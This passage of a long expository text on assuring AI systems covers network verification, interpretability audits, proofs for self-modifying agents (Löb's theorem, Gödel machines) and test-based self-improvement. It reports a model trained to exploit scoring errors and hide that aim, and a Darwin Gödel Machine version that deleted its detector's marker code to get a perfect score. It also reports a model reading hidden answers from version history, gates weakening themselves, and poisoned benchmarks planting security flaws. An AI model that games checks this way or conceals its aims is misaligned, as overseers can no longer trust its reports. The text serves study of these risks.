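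The search also found inputs for which a network violated some other properties. This is an example of premise 4 applied to software that nobody designed line by line. The computer used the network's structure directly, so nobody had to understand why the network gave good advice.

Later methods calculate upper and lower limits for many units at once and can handle much larger networks. VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights in its benchmarks. But a typical proof about such a network shows only that very small changes to the pixels of one particular picture will not change the label, and it does not cover other pictures.

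The kind of property being checked limits verification at least as much as the network's size does. ACAS Xu's inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "an intruder approaching from the left" as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* reported in 2025 that verification still had serious trouble scaling and often could not handle properties that depend on meaning. Language models present both difficulties, since they may have billions of weights or more and "never gives dangerous advice" is not a formula that a proof program can check.

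### Reading a network's features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability pursue goals weaker than proof, such as identifying which internal patterns represent which concepts. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the long list of numbers inside a model as a combination of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and another to flattery.

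In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such tools help people discover what a model does not reveal in conversation. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. For example, the model learned that these systems supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. When asked, the model did not disclose that it aimed to exploit these errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned.

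Three teams found the hidden aim using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual ways of questioning the model. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it. Knowing the aim was more useful than having a list of odd answers, because it let an auditor predict that the model would also exploit other supposed errors in the scoring.

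The result is weaker evidence for inspection than three successes out of four suggest. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, and the data described the scoring errors, so the game doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone. Four teams are also a small sample. The researchers had planted a single aim, which may be easier to find than whatever ordinary training produces.

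In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same language model with the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. In one case, with about 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. If the features were simply the parts of the model, different runs should have found mostly the same ones.

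An auditor who finds a feature for deception can still check it, for instance by suppressing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. The instability matters more when the auditor finds nothing, because another run might have produced the missing feature. So at present, this kind of inspection can reveal a problem but can't show that there is none, which is the same limitation Dijkstra saw in testing.

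A set of labelled features also explains much less than the account of binary search, which lets anyone work out what would happen in a list of 1.5 billion items. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Their survey also lists false confidence from a partial or mistaken explanation among the field's risks. These methods would also fail to find the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have constructed, but they have difficulties with ordinary models even when nobody has hidden anything.

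### Whether behaviour is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible for now to understand a trained network as well as assurance requires, because its behaviour comes from experiment on a limited set of examples. They conclude that nobody can yet assure such a network the way engineers assure flight-control software, and they regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

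Their alternative is to depend on the network as little as possible. A simpler program, which engineers can verify, checks the network's outputs and intervenes when they would break a safety rule. The whole system can then be trustworthy even if the network isn't. This works well when the simpler program can check the rule by itself. But in a self-driving car, it needs the positions of other cars, and detecting them usually takes another trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different methods of perception and limiting each to narrow conditions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

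Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the ability to run a model at will on chosen inputs is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while the ability to interpret its workings is neither. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually stop checking their pulse after receiving a pacemaker. In his account, trust always concerns a stated "contract" about what the model should do, and people judge the model by collecting evidence about its behaviour, including in conditions unlike those of training.

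The examples are weaker than they look. A patient can treat a pacemaker as a black box partly because engineers and regulators have examined how it works. Shen's evidence about behaviour also includes mathematical proofs that link a model's design to what it does, which rely on internal structure that a black-box tester cannot see. If such proofs count as evidence about behaviour, much of his disagreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is about what to call the evidence.

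The remaining disagreement is about explanations that people can read. Shen has a good point that an explanation may itself be untrustworthy, as the unstable features show, and that an opaque model may perform better than a transparent one. But he also accepts that interpretation can reduce the data needed and can help when the contract leaves something out. His method handles failures like the two described above badly. OpenAI's tests did not cover sycophancy, and KataGo's games did not include opponents who build rings. In each case, the evidence about behaviour looked excellent until someone thought to look for the failure or users came across it.

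In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026), one of the inventors of model checking, goes further than Bloomfield and Rushby. He argues that good behaviour alone would not settle whether an autonomous agent deserves trust, because that also depends on how the agent uses its knowledge to reach decisions. He sets a target of about one failure in 10^8 hours for safety-critical systems and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it. His claim about failure rates is easier to defend than his claim about trust. If two agents would behave identically in every situation, it is hard to see how one could be less safe. But a tester observes only some situations, and the way an agent reaches its decisions may be the best available evidence about the rest.

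In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, applied these questions to some of the most capable models in use. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

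METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its reassurance therefore rests mostly on what the models could not yet do, and has to be reconsidered whenever they become more capable.

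## Why self-modification makes the problem harder, and the proposal to require proof

When a company replaces a model, its staff can test the new version before anyone relies on it. But a self-modifying system may change while people are using it, and tests of the old version then no longer describe the system in use (premise 5).

The value of the earlier tests depends on what is known about how the two versions are related. If a program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one, and someone has proved that both return the same output for every list, all the earlier tests of its answers still count. Without such a proof, they are only tests of a similar program, and similarity can mislead, as the seven-line change to IronFleet showed.

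### What a system can change

An AI agent built on a language model can often write itself a new tool or rewrite its *prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives. People can read such a change and restore the old text if necessary. The model's weights stay the same, so earlier tests of the model still partly apply. But the new prompt and tools may give the model inputs that those tests didn't include.

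Changes to the weights are harder to assess because nobody can tell from them which behaviours have changed. Testers have to repeat all their behavioural tests and may need new ones.

Some systems can also change the procedure that decides which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure the gate. It may be a set of tests, a model that scores proposals or an automated reviewer. While the gate works, it can reject harmful changes to the tools or the weights. Once a change weakens the gate, more harmful changes can get through, including some that weaken it further. For example, a gate that runs 1,000 tests might approve a version of itself that runs only ten, because the new version is faster and reached the same verdicts in every trial.

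A system with no command for editing the gate could still build another agent to edit it, as Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks such indirect routes are too complex and subtle for a simple filter to block, so designers have to make sure the system has no motive to use them.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each change independently has a probability q of introducing a serious error. The chance of no error in N changes is then (1 − q)^N. If q is one in a thousand, that chance is 37% for 1,000 changes and 0.7% for 5,000. For a 99% chance of no error in a million changes, q has to be about 10^−8.

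Suppose testers want to confirm that a gate wrongly accepts a change less than once in 10^8 decisions. By the 3/n rule, they need about 3 × 10^8 tests without a failure, using proposals like those the gate will face. If each test takes a second, 1,000 computers can finish in three and a half days. But if every change also alters the gate, the testers have to start again with each version, and testing a million versions would take about 9,500 years. A gate that never changes needs this testing only once if the proposals stay similar. They may not, because a more capable system can propose kinds of changes that no tester thought of.

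The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they are not, and q is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 changes could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the errors always occur together, to 100%, if no two ever do. A q of 10^−8 is strict enough whether or not errors are independent, because the chance of at least one error in a million changes cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 1%. But it may be much stricter than necessary. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gate has a blind spot, and that without one it never makes a mistake. The chance of no error is then at least 99%, however many changes follow. An argument that the gate has no blind spot is therefore worth more than a low error rate measured in tests, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini's assessors gained so much from prior confidence in a design.

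Another assumption is that nobody can undo an error. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an earlier method, the success-story algorithm, that periodically reverses self-changes that have not measurably increased the system's long-term rate of reward. If such a method caught and reversed 99% of errors, q would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and 1,000 changes would leave no lasting error 99% of the time. But the method works only for errors that affect the measurements, and only while the part that measures and restores is intact. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o within days because people outside the model judged its behaviour and controlled the old weights.

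The calculation also assumes that any change could cause a disaster. If only one change in a thousand could do serious harm, a million changes would include 1,000 dangerous ones, and a q of 10^−5 for those would be enough. But someone has to identify the dangerous changes, which requires understanding the system.

The pessimistic calculation best fits changes to the gate, because they can raise the risk of every later change and disable the means of reversing it.

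### A machine that waits for a proof

In 2006, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should prove each change to itself valid before making it. The remaining risk would be that the axioms, the specification or the proof checker is wrong. A million proofs that use the same axioms and checker share most of this risk, so it grows much more slowly with the number of changes than it would if each change were tested on a separate sample.

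Schmidhuber had already described a design of this kind. His *Gödel machine* is a computer whose software can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms about its hardware, the costs and rewards of its actions, how its environment may respond, its own initial program and its goal. The axioms can describe the program that contains them because a program can include a part that prints the whole program. The goal is to maximise *utility*, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

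The machine then works as follows:

1. One part of the software deals with the world, using any ordinary learning method. Another part, the proof searcher, runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher tries out many small programs, each of which can write a candidate rewrite and build a proof about it. A program can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines or recording something the machine has observed about its own state. It therefore cannot insert an invalid step.
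3. The machine checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*. This theorem must state that switching to the rewrite at a particular time t gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search.
4. If the line is a target theorem and t has not yet arrived, the machine sets a switch, waits until t has passed and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

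Proving the target theorem establishes that switching now is better than continuing to search, even though further search might lead to a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber calls a switch backed by such a proof globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

The proof does not need exact utilities. It may be easy to prove, for example, that a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install. The machine can also change its goal, but only if the change is better according to its present goal, so it would refuse Yudkowsky's pill. If its task were to repeat one rewarding action forever, it might prove that it should delete the proof searcher to save time.

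The practical difficulty is finding the proofs. The first proof searcher divides its time among the small programs according to their length. If the right program has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, it receives about one part in 10^20 of the time, so the search may take around 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. The machine can speed up its search, but first it has to find a proof that the faster search is better.

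The Gödel machine also has to ignore any change that it cannot prove is an improvement. This did not trouble Schmidhuber, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either. But people accept improvements without proof all the time, as they did with the telephone exchanges Hoare described.

### Löb's theorem

A deeper problem arises when a machine has to judge another machine that also relies on proofs. A proof system is a set of axioms and rules of logic. A user of a proof system S that includes ordinary arithmetic would like S to prove that its own proofs can be trusted, meaning that for every claim, if S can prove the claim, then the claim is true. The logician Martin Löb showed that S can prove this only for claims that it can already prove.

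Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the argument. Take any claim A, and suppose S has proved that if A has a proof, A is true. Now consider a sentence L that refers to itself:

L: "If L has a proof, then A is true."

Gödel had shown how to write such self-referring sentences in arithmetic. S can now reason like this:

- Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that L has one.
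- L and the fact that L has a proof together imply A, so A has a proof too.
- By the original supposition, A is therefore true.
- So if L has a proof, A is true. But that is exactly what L asserts, so S has now proved L.
- L therefore has a proof, and A follows.

S has proved A using nothing about A except that A is true if S can prove it. If S could prove the same about every claim, it could prove every claim, including that 0 equals 1.

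None of this makes S unreliable. A mathematician may have excellent reasons for trusting S, but not all of them can be proved from S's own axioms.

### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines the effect on self-modifying systems. A *tiling* agent is one that will approve the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which can approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. The general argument for approving the successor has three steps: the successor will act only on proofs in S, whatever S proves is true, and therefore the successor's actions will be safe. Löb's theorem rules out the second step, so the agent cannot give this argument even for an exact copy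 of itself. Researchers call this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, since a strong system can prove that a weaker one is sound. That successor would have to choose an even weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the last.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that reasons in a formal system S and builds an assistant to search for proofs in S. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine has established that the assistant reasons correctly in S, but it cannot conclude from the report that A is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it can already tell that the check will succeed. If the machine had a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the full proof was too long for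 any computer to write out, it could never act on A.

Engineers who verify ordinary software avoid this obstacle because they reason about what a particular program does. They can verify binary search by tracking the positions low and high, without considering whether the program reasons well. A system that replaces its sorting routine can verify the new one in the same way. The obstacle appears when a successor will make decisions that its maker cannot work out in advance, perhaps because the successor is more capable. The maker must then rely mostly on the assumption that the successor will reason correctly.

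This also weakens one of Schmidhuber's assurances. When asked what would stop later changes from being destructive, he replied that the proof of the first change covers all the changes that follow from it. Such a proof would be enough, but the machine may never find one if the value of the first change depends on later proofs being sound.

Designers might avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker fixed and vouching for it themselves. This works best for a property that can be proved separately for each version, such as giving the same outputs as the version before. It helps less when a version's safety depends on what that version will later approve.

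### Attempts to restore trust

Weaver considers a simple repair, letting the machine act on a proof that A has a proof, as well as on a proof of A. This is enough for the assistant and for the proof too long to write. But suppose the machine may act only if a claim holds for every whole number. It might prove that S can prove the claim for each number separately, and still be unable to prove the claim for all of them at once. The machine might also prove that either A is true or A has a proof, without being able to prove either alternative. It ought to act in both cases, but the repair does not allow it to.

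Weaver's own solution adds a new notion, assertibility, to S. A claim is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. The rules let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. They also do not assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Weaver proved that, under these restrictions, the enlarged system can show that all its own theorems are assertible, including those that use the new notion. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the system has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". Weaver also proved that if the axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or that such a statement is assertible.

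A machine that may act on assertible claims could therefore rely on its assistant. Its designers would still have to decide, from outside the system, that assertible claims are good enough to act on, but they would have to decide this only once instead of for every generation. However, Weaver's guarantee covers statements of arithmetic, and a claim that a successor will be safe in the world needs many further assumptions.

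Ahrenbach shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief lead to contradictions when an agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. He proposes a different compromise, using two logics with relaxed axioms that avoid Löb's theorem.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. An agent that cannot prove its successor's decisions are correct might still expect them to be about as good as its own. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on work from 2025 in which an agent knows exactly which action its later self would find best. The newer paper allows this knowledge to be wrong by up to some amount ε, measured in utility, and shows that the agent may then think a self-modification is better than leaving itself alone, but by no more than ε. This holds only if the limit on the error applies to every self-modification the agent might consider.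 Even then, the agent may not tile unless the error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

All of these results, from 2013 onward, are about idealised agents under stated assumptions. None shows how a trained network could justify trusting its successor.

### What no automatic gate can do

In October 2026, Moser and colleagues asked whether any automatic gate could judge every proposed change correctly. Such a gate would have to be *sound*, meaning it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and *complete*, meaning it never rejects one that is. They proved that no gate can be both if it must always reach a decision and handle every possible program.

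Their proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and someone proposes a replacement that does the following:

```
ask the gate whether it would accept this replacement
if it would: output 0
if it would not: output 1
```

If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement scores 1 and would have been an improvement. The gate is wrong either way. The same argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some possible program scores higher than another.

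Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It adds a concrete example of a proposal that exploits the gate. They also proved that no searcher can always return an improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, although this sounds easier than judging every proposal. This holds even if the searcher can read the program that generates the list, because that program can include a proposal whose behaviour depends on the searcher's choice. The researchers checked these theorems in Lean.

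Making the gate's decisions partly random does not help. If a gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal, a computer could try all its possible random choices and take the more likely verdict. That would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder for an attacker to construct the bad proposal, but the proposal still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

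The theorem assumes that programs may run for any length of time and that proposals may depend on the gate. A time limit removes the conflict. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run each one for T steps and find an improvement whenever there is one. The trick replacement no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate within its own T steps, and the gate takes longer than that. Moser and colleagues note that the limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

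A time limit can also let a series of changes raise a program's measured score while reducing the number of tasks it can solve. Imagine a program that solves ten tasks correctly, but too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0. The first change makes it solve one task quickly and fail another completely, so its score rises to 1 while the number of tasks it can solve falls to nine. After five such changes, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. Nobody tried to deceive the gate, and each of its decisions was correct by its own measure. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report a related mismatch in coding agents that edit their own code, between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

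The theorem rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete, so it damages the proposal to require proof less than it may seem. A gate that rejects everything is sound. So is one that accepts a change only with a valid proof that it is an improvement, as long as the proof's axioms are true. Such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. For example, proving that a new program is better than an old one that runs forever requires proving that the old one will never output 1, and no proof system can prove every true statement of this kind. For safety, missing an improvement matters much less than accepting a harmful change. It is still an open question how many useful changes have proofs that a machine could find, and the fact that the gate must miss infinitely many improvements does not answer it.

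### Proofs about an uncertain world

Hibbard doubts that anyone can prove that a real AI will keep to its design as it changes. He gives a theorem that an idealised agent never changes the rule by which it acts if it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility and the world can affect it only through its observations. Real agents meet neither condition, because with limited computing power they can only approximate the best action, and people or accidents can alter their hardware directly.

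Hibbard argues that building the agent on logic would not solve this. An agent has to infer what the world is like from limited observations, with limited computing power, starting from assumed probabilities for different possible worlds, so anything it proves about the world is a statement about probabilities that depends on those assumptions. He concludes that logic-based systems "share many of the problems" of statistical ones. The stronger claim that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates would need further argument.

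Schmidhuber's design illustrates Hibbard's point. A Gödel machine compares expected utilities, so its axioms include a list of probability distributions that might describe its environment. One of his sample theorems is that, under certain conditions, a particular input will have a probability above 99.8% at some point in the next 15,597 steps. The proof covers every distribution on the list. If none of them describes the real environment, the proof is still valid but gives no information about what will happen. Watching for the input might reveal a mistake in the list that rechecking the proof would not.

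But some claims that matter for self-modification are not about the world. Whether two sorting routines always give the same output depends on their code and the hardware, not on which environments are likely. Similarly, if a new version of a system provably makes the same choice as the old one in every situation, its choices are exactly as safe as before, whatever the world is like. Such a proof allows the system to become faster or smaller, but not to make better choices. To show that different choices are better, the system has to make claims about the world, and Hibbard's objection then applies.

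Even there, proofs and estimates can accumulate error differently. If a system proves 1,000 changes from the same assumptions, and those assumptions have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that every proof rests on true assumptions is still 99%. If the system instead accepts each change on an independent estimate with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 1,000 estimates are right is about 0.004%. But when proofs share assumptions, one false assumption may affect every change at once.

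When the agent in Hibbard's own design cannot find a proof that a more efficient algorithm is correct, it tests the algorithm on sample inputs and accepts it if the estimated risk is below a fixed threshold. A threshold that is reasonable for one change may be far too lenient for a million changes.

Hibbard advises estimating and reducing the risk of failure, and testing advanced AI even when someone claims to have proved it safe. He cites Intel's verification of the Core i7 and argues that if processors need tests as well as proofs, so must far more complex AI systems. Intel's engineers had in fact dropped most of the usual tests for the part they verified, but three faults still reached the first chips, which supports his point.

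He proposes testing an AI in a simulated world. A separate system first learns a model of the real world by observation, without acting in it. The AI then acts inside the model, with goals that refer only to the simulation. People look at the results only after the simulation has finished, so the AI cannot offer them favours in return for help. The simulation may predict the future badly, but it shows what kind of future the AI would try to bring about. This could reveal that designers have given the system a harmful goal by accident. A proof that every rewrite preserves the system's goal would not reveal this mistake, only that the system would keep the same goal after each rewrite.

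## Self-modifying systems that rely on tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known working descendant of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, accepts changes based on test results instead of proofs. In the paper that introduced it, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can prove in practice that a typical change to an AI system will help, because the effect depends on how the underlying model was trained and what task it faces. For example, a new testing tool may help an agent in one set-up and confuse it in another.

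### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program around it. The program gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. The system rewrites only the program, and produces a new version in each of 80 rounds:

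1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few offspring, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In the main experiment, only a child that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two went on to a set of 200.
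5. The child joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In step 5, a low score makes a version less likely to have descendants but does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues allow this because a change that lowers the score can lead to a better version later, and the ancestry of their best agent included two such changes. The agent cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

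The best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from open-source Python projects, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One simple change let the agent replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, and another had it attempt a task several times and pick the best result. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed.

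The changes also helped in conditions the system had not trained for. When a newer language model replaced the old one, the original program solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved program solved 59.5%. The version evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. These results are good evidence that the tests had selected for a real improvement in coding.

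### A perfect score without doing the task

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to fix a fault in the language model. When the input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program record special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. After 150 rounds, one version had reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore found nothing, even though the underlying problem remained.

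The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the code. The gaming did not show in the score, but anyone who reads the change can see what it does, which supports premise 4.

Selecting changes by their test scores makes scoring mistakes more dangerous than they would be in an ordinary test. Suppose one change in 100 exploits such a mistake and earns a perfect score. Then 80 independent changes have a 55% chance of including at least one that does, and a system that selects for the highest score will favour it.

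Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found another weakness in the scoring. The files given to the agent for Polyglot-style tasks still contained the hidden tests and reference solutions in their version history. In a successor system with the same weakness, they saw a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look up the answers in that history. The older model behind the published Polyglot scores may not have done so, but the same weakness can become a problem when a newer model is used.

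### Choosing the best of many scores

Even if no version cheats, the highest score is usually above that version's true success rate. Suppose 80 versions are equally good, each able to solve half of all possible tasks, and each attempts 200 tasks chosen at random. Luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If their results are independent, the best of the 80 will score about 58.6% on average, and about one time in five it will score 60% or more. A developer who compared the best score with the true 50% would mistake luck for an improvement of nine or ten points.

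For N versions and n tasks, the average excess is at most

√(ln N / 2n),

which is 10.5 points for 80 versions and 200 tasks. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions and is at most 19 points for a million. With 20,000 tasks instead of 200, it is at most about one point for 80 versions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of 30 points on SWE-bench is too large to explain in this way, and few of its versions reached the 200-task stage. The Polyglot results do show the expected pattern. The best version scored 38% on the 50 tasks used to select it, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Since the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, its score on the rest must have been even lower. A developer can avoid this error by testing the selected version again on tasks that were not used to choose it.

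The formula assumes that nobody used the test results to write the versions. A self-improving system does use them, which can make the error much larger. For example, suppose a program answers 200 yes/no questions from a list of guesses. It changes each guess in turn and keeps the change if its score rises. After trying all 200 changes, it scores 100% but has learned nothing that would help it answer a new question.

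Real systems are less crude, but Pu, Gao and colleagues warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that repeated use of a test can reveal information about tasks meant to stay hidden. Their survey also cites work in which a model's reviews of its code became more favourable while the code got worse.

### When one set of tests can judge many changes

The list of guesses could reach 100% because it can fit any pattern of answers. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that this kind of flexibility determines whether data can guarantee anything about a self-modifying system.

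*VC dimension* measures the flexibility of a family of yes/no rules. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger. A list of guesses that can grow without limit has an infinite VC dimension.

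Their theorem concerns the whole set of rules that a system could reach by modifying itself. If this set has a finite VC dimension, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a rule close to the best one in the set, whatever process produces the examples. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every such process. Limiting the complexity of each version separately does not guarantee a finite dimension, because infinitely many simple versions can together fit any pattern.

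For example, a learner might separate "yes" from "no" with a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x, and add a higher power whenever that improves its score. Each addition looks helpful, but without a limit on the powers, the learner can eventually fit any finite set of data, including the errors in it.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation.** On a separate set of examples, the new version's error rate is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
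- **Capacity.** The new version belongs to a family with a limited VC dimension, which the designers fixed before seeing any results from those examples.

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. The designers choose ε so that, with high probability, the measured error rate of every version in the family is within ε of its true error rate. The measured rate can then be too low for the new version by at most ε and too high for the old one by at most ε, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ means a true improvement of at least τ. Since ε applies to the whole family, the system can use the same examples to test any number of changes. The rule also limits how many changes the system can accept. If the error rate starts at 50% and each accepted change must reduce it by at least two percentage points, the system can accept at most 25.

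The drawback is a demanding standard of evidence. For a family of 80 possible versions and 200 examples, a standard formula gives an ε of 14 points for 95% confidence, so a new version would have to score at least 28 points better than the old one. With 20,000 examples, the required improvement falls to 2.8 points, and it rises only to 4.2 if the family has a million possible versions.

Open-ended systems have far more possible versions. There are about 2^80,000 Python programs of up to 10,000 characters, so even an ε of five percentage points would require about 11 million examples. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such length limit.

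Such a system may still work well without a guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theorems predict, as the evolved coding agents did on unfamiliar tasks. Even their guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same unchanging population as real use. It also covers only average error, so a change could reduce common mistakes by two points, pass both gates and introduce a disastrous failure in one case in a million.

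Fresh tests offer another way to control errors over many changes. Pu and colleagues describe methods that divide a fixed allowance for wrong acceptances among successive updates. If a developer will tolerate a 1% chance of ever accepting a version that fails more than once in 1,000 cases, the first candidate can have half of that allowance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and the kth 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than the full 1%.

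The first candidate must then pass about 5,300 new random tests without a failure, the thousandth about 18,400 and the millionth about 32,200. This weakens the compounding argument considerably, because the millionth candidate needs only about six times as many tests as the first. But the method has the same limits as the 3/n rule.

### Flaws that outlast their source

A system that helps build its successor can pass on a flaw that no longer appears in the source code. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic example in a lecture about compilers. The C compiler was written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to build each new one.

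*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless case. To add a new symbol for a character to a compiler, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The programmer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the new compiler already translates the symbol to 11. Each later compiler gets the number from the one that built it, although 11 no longer appears in the source.

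Thompson used the same principle to hide a flaw. He altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it recognise the compiler's own source and add both alterations to any new compiler it built. He could then restore the original source, and the altered compiler would still build another altered compiler from it.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. The flaw remained in the compiled program, where careful enough inspection could find it, though he warned that flaws are harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. Compiling the clean source with an unrelated, sound compiler would remove the flaw.

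Roesner and Kohno studied whether self-modifying coding agents could inherit flaws in a similar way. They let three published systems improve themselves on contaminated benchmarks, then gave later generations ordinary programming tasks. In seven of the eleven runs they report, all 30 solutions they sampled contained a security weakness. Agents that evolved on clean versions of the benchmarks produced no solutions with such weaknesses.

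The outcome depended on the system and the language model. The researchers could affect the Darwin Gödel Machine only after altering one of its internal instructions, and even then with only one of the three models they tried. The original instructions were for general improvements to the agent, which probably helped protect it. The other two systems needed no alteration. In one of them, three language-model reviewers examine each proposed change, but they let the harmful ones through.

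The weakness often persisted when the agents continued to evolve on clean tasks. In the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 28 of 30 solutions still contained it. A general security benchmark reduced the number only to 27, while a benchmark designed to penalise this particular weakness reduced it to eight. A clean test does not remove a flaw that it doesn't measure, and someone must suspect a particular weakness before they can design a test for it. Unlike Thompson's flaw, these weaknesses were visible in the agents' code or written instructions, so a person who read the changes could have found them.

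### Harm that the score does not measure

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines changes that earn the same score but differ in safety. In one of its small simulated worlds, an agent has to cross a room without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of the agent's program reached the destination in five steps and earned the same reward of 50. On a separate safety score, hidden from the system, two received 50 and two received 0. A gate that uses only the reward and the number of steps must treat all four alike at any threshold.

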